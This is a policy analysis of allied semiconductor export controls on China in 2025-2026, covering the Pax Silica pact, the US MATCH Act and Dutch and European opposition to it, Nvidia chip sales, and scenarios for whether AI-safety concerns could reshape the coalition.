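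The Pax Silica texts, like the Dutch chip rules, don't name a target country, but many people still think the pact is about China. The Chinese foreign ministry criticised "exclusive groupings", and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a comment in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the members of blockading the AI supply chain. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that the pact is widely seen as a way to shut China out, but quotes an unnamed source who warned against reading too much into a text that does not single China out.

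The declaration contains no export rule. The members will set up working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the US government has announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica and offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but it is unclear how much of this money it has committed. A system that could detect mislabelled shipments might help catch smuggled AI chips, whatever the reason for controlling them.

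The actual chip control released on 15 November was a US Commerce Department rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced US chips in other countries' data centres, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. Signing the declaration doesn't guarantee better terms, since the department's November restrictions on foundry customers also apply to chip designers in Singapore, a signatory.

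### Did the Netherlands sign?

The Netherlands was not among the ten original signatories and appears not to have joined since. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). No report of a Dutch signature had appeared by early December. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily still mentioned the United States and nine participants, but it may have been describing only the original ceremony.

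That same day, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, was in Beijing. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, agreed on the importance of contacts about semiconductor technology and of talks between the two governments on export controls. They also welcomed further exchanges on AI development and safety. Government.nl's *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026) lists these commitments in separate paragraphs and does not link them. The Dutch government did not publicly offer China access to chips in return for safer AI.

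The visit may have made it a bad week to sign an American pact. The Dutch may also have held back because of the MATCH Act, or to wait for the rest of the EU. A disagreement over AI safety is less likely, since they had joined Pax Silica in June even though its stated aims were also economic.

The four main joint texts show how separate the two subjects have become:

| Text | Catastrophic AI risk? | Chip supply? | US | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
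|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Hardly | No | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | None reported | Yes | Signed | Joined June 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | No | No | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | No | Yes | Signed | Apparently not | Signed | Signed |

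Japan signed all four texts. Within six days in November, it endorsed one about losing control of AI and another about protecting the supply chains AI depends on, and it evidently saw no conflict between them.

### Looking for a chip decision that the safety split changed

The allies have added more chip controls since the February 2025 summit, which suggests that the split over AI safety has not damaged their coordination. The Dutch and Japanese additions of April 2025 are weak evidence for this, because both governments had prepared them before the summit. But the EU also added chips and tools to its common list in November 2025 and again a year later.

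Signing the Paris statement, which the United States rejected, does not seem to have made countries slower to join American chip pacts. At least six of the nine US partners in San Francisco had signed it. Britain, which refused to sign it in 2025, signed both of the November 2026 texts.

Sjoerdsma's reported objections to the MATCH Act were about who decides on chip controls, not the American attitude to AI safety. He wanted cooperation to be voluntary and between equals, according to Phoenix Television (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster.

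These tests can't rule out a private effect. Officials who have argued about AI safety may trust each other less when they discuss chips, and nobody would announce it. But other disputes had visible effects on chip policy over the same period, so a large effect from the safety split should have been visible too.

### Tariffs, Ukraine and sovereignty

The joint trade statement of August 2025 linked tariffs to chips. In it, the EU accepted American tariffs of 15 percent on most of its goods and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also said it planned to adopt security requirements in line with Washington's, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The EU thus agreed in principle to guard the chips as Washington wanted, seven months after objecting to limits on its chip purchases. The US government has also considered using tariffs to enforce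 export controls. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed using "secondary tariffs" and the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop allies from selling China what American firms could not.

The war in Ukraine affected chip policy in two ways. Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement pushed European governments to control chips outside it, which probably changed the form of their controls more than the Paris summit did. The war also made Europe more dependent on Washington. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and European leaders spent much of the year trying to keep American support. When Šefčovič defended the trade deal that summer, he said it was also about security and Ukraine. That dependence may have made the EU more willing to accept American terms on technology.

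Disputes over sovereignty best explain the Dutch position. They led the Netherlands to take over the licensing of two ASML models in 2024, before the Paris summit, and sovereignty is the main Dutch objection to the MATCH Act. A wider dispute over sovereignty began in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with tariffs for opposing an American takeover of Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days. Since that dispute did not stop the Dutch from joining Pax Silica five months later, a disagreement about AI safety was unlikely to do so.

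### What the split may have prevented

The safety split could still have stopped the allies from basing new chip controls on AI safety. Before 2025, the US government had an AI Safety Institute, an export control bureau in the same department and, eventually, a chip rule partly justified by the risk of AI misuse. It could plausibly have proposed a joint text with its allies linking AI safety to chip controls. After Paris, a Dutch or Japanese official who suggested withholding chipmaking tools to prevent an AI accident would have had no obvious partner in Washington.

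The split removed an opportunity to link chip controls to AI safety, but the loss may have been small, because the allies had shown little sign of pursuing such a link. Although the Biden administration had two years after the allied deal of January 2023 to make one, both it and the Dutch government justified their chip controls mainly on other grounds.

The US still has some of the institutions it would need for safety-based chip controls. CAISI and the export control bureau both remain in the Commerce Department, so the officials who test models work for the same secretary as those who decide on chip licences. Bessent was discussing AI safety with Beijing in the same month that his colleagues were organising allies to coordinate on chips. The US government could connect the two subjects, but in November 2026 it was still handling them in separate talks with largely different partners.

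## What happened to allied support when Washington's own line on China wavered?

The Dutch government kept its chip controls through 2025 and 2026 while the White House loosened some of its own, and nothing suggests that Japan or South Korea dropped theirs. But the Netherlands, the European Commission and France oppose the next round of controls, which Congress wants to press on allies through the MATCH Act.

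These two years are only a partial test of what allies do when the rivalry rationale (the case for controls based on competition with China) weakens in Washington. The White House didn't invite the allies to relax anything, and Congress was pushing the other way.

### What the White House sold and traded

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an AI chip designed to stay within the 2023 American limits, without a licence. By July the administration had reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Officials still argued in terms of rivalry with China, but they now said the US would compete better if Chinese developers depended on American chips rather than Huawei's.

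In December 2025 President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which performs more than six times as many operations per second as the H20, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. Congress had just dropped the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The act would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

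The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so every 100,000 sold to China would add about 10% to the roughly one million H100-equivalents already there. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. At the H100's 2025 price of about $31,000, that revenue would equal about 77,000 chips, though Nvidia may have sold a cheaper mix. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China.

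Anyone worried about catastrophic AI would find these priorities odd. The safety case for restricting finished AI processors is one of the strongest, while the case for the ban on immersion DUV machines that members of Congress want from the Dutch is weak. Taking a share of the revenue does nothing to reduce whatever danger the chips pose.

The administration also traded away a control. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to firms they own by half or more. Under that autumn's trade truce, Washington suspended the rule for a year, and Beijing suspended its new rare earth restrictions. In 2026 the two governments opened a dialogue on AI, including on ways to warn each other of dangerous incidents.

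However, the White House kept its restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using large clusters of American chips abroad. Eastland adds that Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China. An ally could reasonably conclude that Washington still saw China as a rival but treated some controls as negotiable.

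### How the MATCH Act would work

House members introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties did the same on 13 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors for the House bill.

ChinaTalk treats the bill as Congress's response to a standstill. As of June 2026, the government had not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024. So the White House's softer line seems to have helped produce a tougher demand on the allies. The bill would also bind the White House by ordering the Commerce Department to maintain controls that a president can now relax.

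The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) restricts both machines and factories. Its "countrywide controls" require a licence for certain machines anywhere in a country of concern, including China, and a policy of refusing that licence. The list of machines must include all immersion DUV lithography machines and certain etching and deposition tools, including some that make the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM.

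The factory rules are broader, because they cover every item the United States can claim authority over, down to ordinary tools and spare parts. They apply to the plants of five Chinese firms:

- SMIC and Hua Hong, which make chips for other companies;
- CXMT and YMTC, which make memory;
- Huawei, which designs AI chips and has been building its own manufacturing.

They also apply to the firms' subsidiaries and joint ventures, to other Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and to Chinese toolmakers.

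The process would take about five months:

1. American diplomats start asking the allies to adopt matching rules as soon as the bill becomes law.
2. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and factories. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives for the allies.
3. Within 150 days, the Commerce Department applies the restrictions to American suppliers. Officials also certify whether each allied supplier has matched them.
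4. An ally that is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" can get a single extension of up to 90 days.
5. If an ally has still not matched the rules, officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would seriously harm national security. The Commerce Department must then impose American controls on that country's exports and refuse licences for servicing.
6. The department can lift those controls once the ally adopts rules with the same practical effect. If the ally later weakens its rules, the American ones must return within 60 days of that finding.

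Washington could not directly block the first EUV sale in 2019 because the machine contained too little American technology, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had to persuade the Dutch prime minister, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary by an opponent of the bill. The Senate text covers foreign goods with any American content. It still describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", but a Dutch refusal would no longer prevent Washington from blocking a sale.

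The Dutch would find the servicing rules hardest to copy in time. The bill defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. Dutch law has no general licence requirement for an engineer's work, so even a willing government would probably need new legislation. 150 days is very little time to pass it.

### Two versions of the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 22 April, by 36 to 8 according to Amuse on X. ChinaTalk describes the House and Senate bills as identical in substance, but the text put before the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), differs in ways that would matter to the allies.

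| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| **Time for allies to match** | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| **Immersion DUV machines** | Names them all | Covers lithography through technical classifications |
| **Chinese firms** | Names five | Names none, but covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law |
| **Servicing at the listed factories** | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with no set policy of refusal |
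| **When American controls follow** | After officials certify that diplomacy failed and delay would do serious harm | Unless officials certify that all allied suppliers have complied |
| **Expiry** | None | After five years |

Tom's Hardware notes that the original draft also listed cryogenic etching equipment separately. The House text doesn't, although American rules already restrict such tools for advanced logic chips.

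The House version is less strict on servicing and gives allies more time, but it gives American officials less freedom to hold off on controls. Under the Senate text, an administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could decline to certify that delay was doing serious harm. Under the House text, controls follow for any ally that hasn't complied, and officials can't use the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

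The House text also says American controls must return if an ally weakens its "licensing administration policies or practices". Today a Dutch minister can keep a machine on the control list and quietly approve more sales. Under this clause, doing so could bring American controls back even if the Dutch rule had not changed.

### How the bill got into the defence package

Members of Congress often attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because it has passed every year for decades. A June filing with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed the House's MATCH text as an amendment. On 13 July, Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim submitted amendment 6585 to the Senate's defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Amuse on X identifies this amendment as the Senate's MATCH text.

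On 12 November the chairs of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and the Chinese Communist Party called for the defence bill to include the MATCH Act and three other export control bills, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The related bills deal mainly with finished chips:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress stop export licences.
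- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- A bill on remote access would stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act now includes provisions to this effect.

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, after pressure from Washington. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it said it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The reversal may have made it harder for Washington to persuade allies that their own companies should give up sales to China for the sake of security.

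According to the Hindustan Times, the scandal revived bills that had stalled for more than a year. That explanation fits the chip bills better than the MATCH Act, which had already cleared its House committee by a wide margin. Nvidia doesn't make chipmaking machines, but its weakness made it harder to keep the whole package out of the defence bill. Republican leaders also had reason to hurry because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

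On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the final defence package. Unnamed people who spoke to Eastland said his was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. They also said the MATCH Act no longer banned servicing outright and would instead require toolmakers to get American permission for it.

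That change resembles the House text, but Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December. Press accounts give different deadlines for the allies. The Hindustan Times says eight months, which could be either the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected him to sign because Trump wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

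### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government objected within weeks of the bill's introduction, and its objections grew stronger over the year. When trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma visited Washington, he opposed only parts of the bill. In October, IO+ reported that the government wanted the whole bill dropped. By 18 November, the government was calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

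A week later, foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," according to Reuters, as cited by Zhang. It is striking that an ally promised to fight an American security bill in the capital of the country the bill targets. But he promised to stop a new rule, and neither these remarks nor the published summary of his talks offers to drop an existing one.

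Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill reckless and unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, according to UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet relaying Politico. He planned to write to Congress, as Dutch members of parliament had already done. According to Amuse on X, he also intended to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. European officials feared that the final vote would come before they could make their case.

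The Dutch still objected mainly to losing the power to decide. They preferred to judge sales to China case by case, according to IO+, and ministers had taken much the same position in 2022, well before the H200 decision. They also had a financial reason to object, because up to $9 billion of ASML's sales to China was at stake, according to IO+.

### The European Commission and France

European governments soon backed the Dutch. EU trade ministers discussed the bill with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Afterwards, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that Brussels and Washington both wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced technology, but that controls among allies should be coordinated and not imposed, according to a Lithuanian report from tv3.lt, *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. He added that the EU already had effective export controls.

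France was more threatening. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would respond if European companies such as ASML were harmed. The EU could do so under a law it has had since 2023 for countering economic pressure from other countries. Germany also has a direct interest. UA.News reports that the rules could affect Zeiss and Trumpf, German companies that are important suppliers to ASML.

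Sjoerdsma said his EU colleagues had given the Netherlands significant support and regarded the bill as a European problem. He also welcomed the Americans' willingness to keep talking. He described implementing the law as a choice the administration could make, which is truer of the Senate text than of the House text.

European support matters because the bill puts pressure on each supplier country separately. If the EU retaliated as a bloc, Washington would have to weigh ASML's sales against its whole trading relationship with Europe. But the EU depends on American support for Ukraine and was still carrying out its 2025 trade deal with the United States, which would make it harder to carry out a threat to retaliate.

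### Japan and South Korea

Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean government is known to have commented publicly on the MATCH Act. Both may have lobbied in private, so their silence is weak evidence of support.

Japan has at least as much commercial reason to object as the Netherlands, since Tokyo Electron depends more heavily on China than ASML does. But Japan was in its own trade dispute with Beijing in 2026 and had little to gain from campaigning publicly against Washington. It could also let the Dutch campaign and still benefit if the bill failed or became milder.

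South Korea has less to lose from the bill's main provisions, because both texts exempt exports to the existing Samsung and SK hynix factories in China. The exemption ends if a plant passes to a Chinese owner, and it doesn't cover plants built later.

The industry is unsure about repairs because the countrywide controls cover both exports and servicing, but the exemption mentions only exports. Congress probably didn't mean to let a Korean plant import a machine and then forbid anyone to fix it, since the separate servicing rules for listed factories are aimed at Chinese companies. A Korean company would still want written confirmation that repairs are allowed.

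### The double standard over Nvidia

European critics complain that Washington asks its allies to give up sales while letting its own companies keep theirs. According to IO+, they point out that "American companies keep getting exemptions despite Washington's national-security arguments", with Nvidia's revenue-sharing deal as the example. IO+ also reports that Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, Dutch and German members of the European Parliament, argue that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American technology policy.

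The complaint was fair when the MATCH Act appeared. In December 2025 the White House had approved a powerful AI chip for China, and four months later members of Congress wanted to stop ASML from selling machines that might help China make weaker ones. But the White House and Congress had different policies. Many of the bill's sponsors also wanted to restrict Nvidia, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, backed tighter limits on both Nvidia and ASML.

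For chipmaking tools, the rules are instead unfair to American companies. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research already cannot service machines in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk. The sponsors stress this disparity, and Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to "level the global playing field" for American technology companies.

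If the defence bill passes with all three measures, it will answer part of the European complaint, because Nvidia as well as ASML would face limits written into law. The limits would still be unequal. The ban on Blackwell-class chips is guaranteed for only 18 months and applies to chips more advanced than the H200, while the MATCH Act would last five years in the House version and indefinitely in the Senate's.

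### Why the old controls stayed

There is no public sign that the Dutch asked for relief from the restrictions on ASML after the H200 decision. It would have been a good moment to ask if they had imposed those restrictions only because the White House cared about China. EUV machines stayed off the market in China, and the licence requirements for newer and older immersion DUV machines remained. The Netherlands was also among the EU countries that agreed in April 2026 to control more chips and tools, four months after the H200 decision and in the same month that the MATCH Act appeared.

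The Dutch decision to keep their controls suggests that they have security reasons of their own, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Washington had relaxed its limits on certain finished chips but not on chipmaking machines. If the Dutch had licensed more machines for China, the Commerce Department could still have blocked many of them, and Congress would have been furious. A government that feared only American penalties would have behaved in much the same way. Controls with no end date also survive through inertia, because removing them requires a minister to make a decision and take the blame for it.

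The Nvidia sales probably didn't cause the resistance to new controls. The MATCH Act would require far more of the allies than they have accepted before, set a deadline, and impose American control if they missed it. The Dutch would very probably have opposed it even if Washington had never sold China a single H200. The sales mainly gave European critics a good argument, and no Dutch minister has publicly cited them as the reason for opposing the bill. European governments themselves wrote the new controls that the Dutch accepted in 2026.

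American pressure may still work, as it did in 2024, when the Dutch copied American restrictions on two ASML models to get the licensing back. Amuse on X cites this as proof that a president can win allied cooperation without the MATCH Act. It supports the bill's sponsors equally well, because step 6 of the Senate text offers the allies the same deal. Controls won this way would depend on Washington's continued willingness to enforce them, and recent White House policy gives the allies reason to doubt that willingness.

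### Did anyone argue from AI safety?

Neither version of the MATCH Act gives catastrophic AI risk as a reason. Both mention AI as a technology that is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power", and both aim to give toolmakers equal rules. Under the Senate text, a tool it doesn't list by name can escape the countrywide controls if China and the other countries of concern make enough comparable tools to meet 75 percent of their combined demand. That test makes sense if the aim is to keep an advantage, but a safety rule would depend on what someone could do with the machine, whoever had made it.

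The bill's reported opponents did not appeal to AI safety either. The Dutch, Šefčovič and Forissier spoke of sovereignty, cooperation and harm to European companies, while ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competition. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had as much as a 65 percent chance of passing, but Marketplace quotes no safety argument from him. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but mainly for strategic reasons. Others may have made a safety argument in less visible places, such as private meetings with congressional staff.

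The Chip Security Act comes closest to what a safety advocate might design, because it would track advanced chips sent to any country. It is meant to catch chips diverted to China, but the same tracking could help enforce a limit on every large developer.

The MATCH Act would make it harder for the allies to adopt a safety-based policy on DUV machines. The Dutch could keep their country-neutral wording, because the bill accepts any policy with "the same practical effect". But the bill also requires a general policy of refusing to sell immersion DUV machines to Chinese fabs. A Dutch scheme that allowed such sales in return for regular inspections would fail that test, even if inspectors confirmed that a fab made only car chips, and American controls could replace it.

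## Can the coalition hold if its members have different reasons for the same controls?

If the Dutch minister refuses a licence to export an ASML machine to China, the machine can't make chips there, whatever the reason for the refusal. The allies have never had quite the same reasons. Washington wants to stay ahead of China, Dutch defence officials fear Chinese weapons, and South Korea depends on American licences. These differences cause little trouble while governments apply existing rules, but they matter more when governments have to change a rule or make an exception.

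### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of arrangement an "incompletely theorized agreement" in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). People agree on a result and a modest explanation for it, but not on the deeper principles. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because ecosystems need the species, or because an obscure species may yield a medicine.

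One of his examples is close to the allies' situation. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission had to write sentencing guidelines, but they could not agree how to rank crimes by seriousness and had no good evidence on which sentences deter people. So they gave up on a general theory and started from the average of past sentences. European governments did something similar when they copied American thresholds for AI chips but applied them to every country outside the EU.

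Sunstein thinks such agreements also make defeat easier to accept, because when judges avoid grand theories, the losing side loses "a decision, but not the world". A Dutch minister can likewise accept a control on EUV machines without declaring China an enemy or predicting that AI will escape human control.

But Sunstein is mainly writing about courts, which can enforce their decisions on both sides, while allied governments can leave an agreement. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper that applies his idea to AI policy, warns that these agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out in advance where they stop applying. The paper's worst case is an agreement on vague principles that leads to no particular policy. Chip lists mostly avoid that problem, since engineers can measure whether a chip exceeds a threshold.

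The legal grounds for the controls are vague. "Public security", for example, could cover both Chinese missiles and a runaway AI model. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) notes that agreement on a general aspiration can hide deep disagreement about particular cases.

### What sanctions research says about mixed motives

Similar coalitions form to impose economic sanctions, and they often begin with one government pressing others through persuasion, threats and promises, according to Martin's *Coercive Cooperation*. Martin examined 99 sanctions cases since 1945 and studied four episodes in more detail, including the Siberian pipeline dispute. She concluded that a leading government wins cooperation when its commitments are credible, and that they are credible when an international institution is involved and the government bears heavy costs itself. By this account, the pressure behind the allied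 chip deal was fairly normal.

It is less certain that such coalitions achieve much. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, noted that earlier studies had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. He blamed weak enforcement. Governments join and then backslide as costs build up, which gives the target a reason to wait. An international organisation can prevent this by reassuring members that others are complying, helping them resist lobbying at home, and arranging payments to those that lose most.

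In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan later used a newer set of cases and found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often than unilateral ones. They also found that the result depends on the number of issues at stake and on whether an institution is involved. The allies have no such institution for chips, since "Wassenaar minus one" coordinates only their lists.

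This research is mostly about whether sanctions made a government change its policy, but today's chip controls are mainly meant to limit what Chinese firms can build. Peez (2026) writes in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that sanctions have a poor record of forcing policy changes and a better one of constraining what a target can do. The allies can therefore probably tolerate different motives as long as they only want to slow Chinese computing. If they wanted China to accept inspections in return for chips, they would have to agree on what to demand and what to offer.

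### One licence request, four answers

Suppose a civilian laboratory in Shanghai with no known military customers asks to buy 20,000 AI chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100. The laboratory offers to admit foreign inspectors, keep its models' weights on secured machines, and let outsiders test each model before release.

| Reason for the controls | Likely answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
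| Rivalry | Refuse, because a careful laboratory can still help China catch up | A judgement that America gains more if Chinese developers depend on its chips |
| Misuse | Approve, if the weights stay secret and the laboratory checks its users | Signs that thieves or the Chinese state could take the model |
| Loss of control | Refuse, unless the planned training run is below a limit that also binds American laboratories | Good evidence that larger models are safe |
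| Leverage for an agreement | Wait, because one laboratory's promise doesn't bind China | China accepts oversight of all its frontier developers |

Officials who share a reason for the controls could still disagree, as the White House and many in Congress did over H200 sales. The misuse argument depends largely on whether the Chinese government would demand the model weights. Inspectors could report such a demand, but they couldn't get the weights back.

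Governments worried about loss of control would have to choose a limit. On the earlier assumptions, 20,000 such chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is below the 10²⁶ FLOP at which South Korea's law begins to impose special duties, but seven times the EU's threshold and 70 times the most that Scher and colleagues would allow.

Washington would decide this request alone, because the chips are American. The allies would face the same disagreement if the laboratory asked for Korean memory, or if its chip supplier ordered a Dutch machine.

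### New items, Chinese offers and an end date

When the allies consider expanding their export control lists, a government that wants to hold back Chinese industry might propose adding tools for making older chips. A government that fears catastrophic AI would rather cover rented computing, including computing rented from American companies. Each would see little point in the other's proposal, so the allies would mainly add items that serve both purposes.

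China could also make an offer that satisfies only some members. If it guaranteed supplies of rare earths, Japan and the Netherlands might allow more sales of chipmaking machines in return. A member worried about AI accidents would gain nothing from that deal and would prefer inspections of China's largest data centres. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of China might reject both. China could break most equipment controls by persuading just one supplier.

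The hardest question for the coalition is when to end the controls. Peez writes that sanctions work better when they have narrow aims, clear conditions for ending them and milestones that the target can reach. He adds that governments should lift sanctions together if they want to use relief as leverage, as the United States and Europe did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The chip allies have no common conditions for ending their controls. Neither the Dutch rule nor the Senate's version of the MATCH Act has an end date. Not having to agree on when to end the controls makes it easier for the allies to start together, but it also means a member that loses interest can leave without breaking any promise.

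The next four scenarios test how much this matters. The forecasts are inferences from the governments' interests and past conduct, and most could easily be wrong in detail.

### If Washington and Beijing agree on AI safety

If the United States and China agreed to limit the largest training runs and to inspect each other's data centres, controls on AI chips, HBM and EUV machines would probably survive in a different form. Chips could be sold to inspected Chinese buyers but not to buyers outside the agreement. The two governments would still need the allies. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Bans on selling and servicing immersion DUV machines in China would lose most of their purpose, though inspectors might still visit the fabs.

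The allies would not all have to fear losing control of AI to support the same export controls. Scher and colleagues note that people worried about misuse, mass unemployment or international instability could support the same halt, which is Sunstein's idea applied to a treaty.

South Korea would probably be the first ally to want to leave, because its government is still trying to catch up in AI. But with both great powers enforcing the agreement, it would more likely ask for an exemption than leave.

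Japan might have the opposite complaint, that the agreement gave China too much even with inspectors in place, because it sees China as a threat. RAND research described by Harold (2025), in *Working with Japan and Korea to Compete with China on AI*, found that the United States, Japan and South Korea share an understanding of the threat from China, North Korea and Russia.

### If relations improve without a safety agreement

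A trade settlement that left out AI safety would weaken the rivalry rationale without replacing it. Governments would probably keep their licence requirements but grant more licences, as they did after CoCom closed. They would probably relax the limits on older DUV machines first and on EUV machines last, because Dutch defence officials had their own objections to EUV exports.

Washington would in effect leave first by making the deal. Among the allies, the Netherlands would probably be the first to follow. Its government could approve more ASML licences without changing any law, and China is not its most urgent security problem. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues that Europe's main threat is Russia, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026).

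European governments might reopen their markets before the United States and China reach a deal. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* reports that European leaders fear any part of American policy could change in an agreement with China. A government that expects this has reason to avoid being the last to reopen.

South Korean firms would benefit as soon as Washington relaxed the American rules that bind them, so Seoul would have few controls of its own to drop. Japan would probably keep its restrictions longest because of its own fears about China, although Tokyo Electron would have a strong interest in looser rules.

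The Dutch kept their controls after the H200 decision, which is the best evidence against this forecast. But that decision didn't cover chipmaking machines, so the Dutch have yet to face this choice.

### If the rivalry continues and American firms face no binding limits

This scenario is closest to the situation in December 2026, when the White House accord with the leading AI companies was still voluntary. All the existing controls would probably survive, because the pressures that produced them would remain. Congress might add more.

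The Netherlands would be the most likely to break with its allies, by refusing new limits on DUV machines and servicing rather than by selling EUV machines. South Korea is more exposed to American pressure, and Japan has so far objected less in public.

A safety argument would add little to the controls in this case. If the United States asked for further restrictions on safety grounds, Dutch ministers could fairly ask why ASML should give up sales to reduce a danger that American labs were still free to create.

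### If an AI system causes a disaster

Public incidents have changed AI policy before. *Bridging the Gap* cites the public backlash against discriminatory software for sorting British visa applications. But the AI incidents of 2026 did not lead the Dutch cabinet to connect safety with ASML's exports. That would probably take deaths or lasting damage, and the effect on the coalition would depend on who caused them.

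If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its model, allies concerned about rivalry with China and allies concerned about AI safety would both have reason to favour tighter controls. The Dutch might then accept limits on servicing at fabs that make AI chips, and no ally would have an obvious reason to leave the coalition.

After an American accident, the allies would be more likely to demand limits on American developers. If Washington agreed, controls on AI chips and HBM could expand to cover every country, and South Korea would again be the most likely to object. If Washington refused, the Netherlands would probably be the first to stop cooperating on new restrictions against China. It would still have good reason not to sell EUV machines to China, because doing so would add to the danger.

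A terrorist attack planned with an openly available model would do the least to strengthen chip controls. The model would already be public, so governments would be more likely to restrict the release of new models and to check who rents computing power.

### Would anyone believe a safety argument from Washington?

Allies and Beijing have reason to suspect that safety is a new justification for the old aim as long as the controls place no burden on American companies. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, for example, cloud companies in South-East Asia need a US licence for advanced chips, but US-headquartered companies are exempt if they report their shipments, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reports that Chinese firms can still lease data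 centres inside the United States.

A dangerous model would be just as dangerous if its developer trained it in the United States, though Washington can reasonably answer that it supervises American companies more easily than foreign ones.

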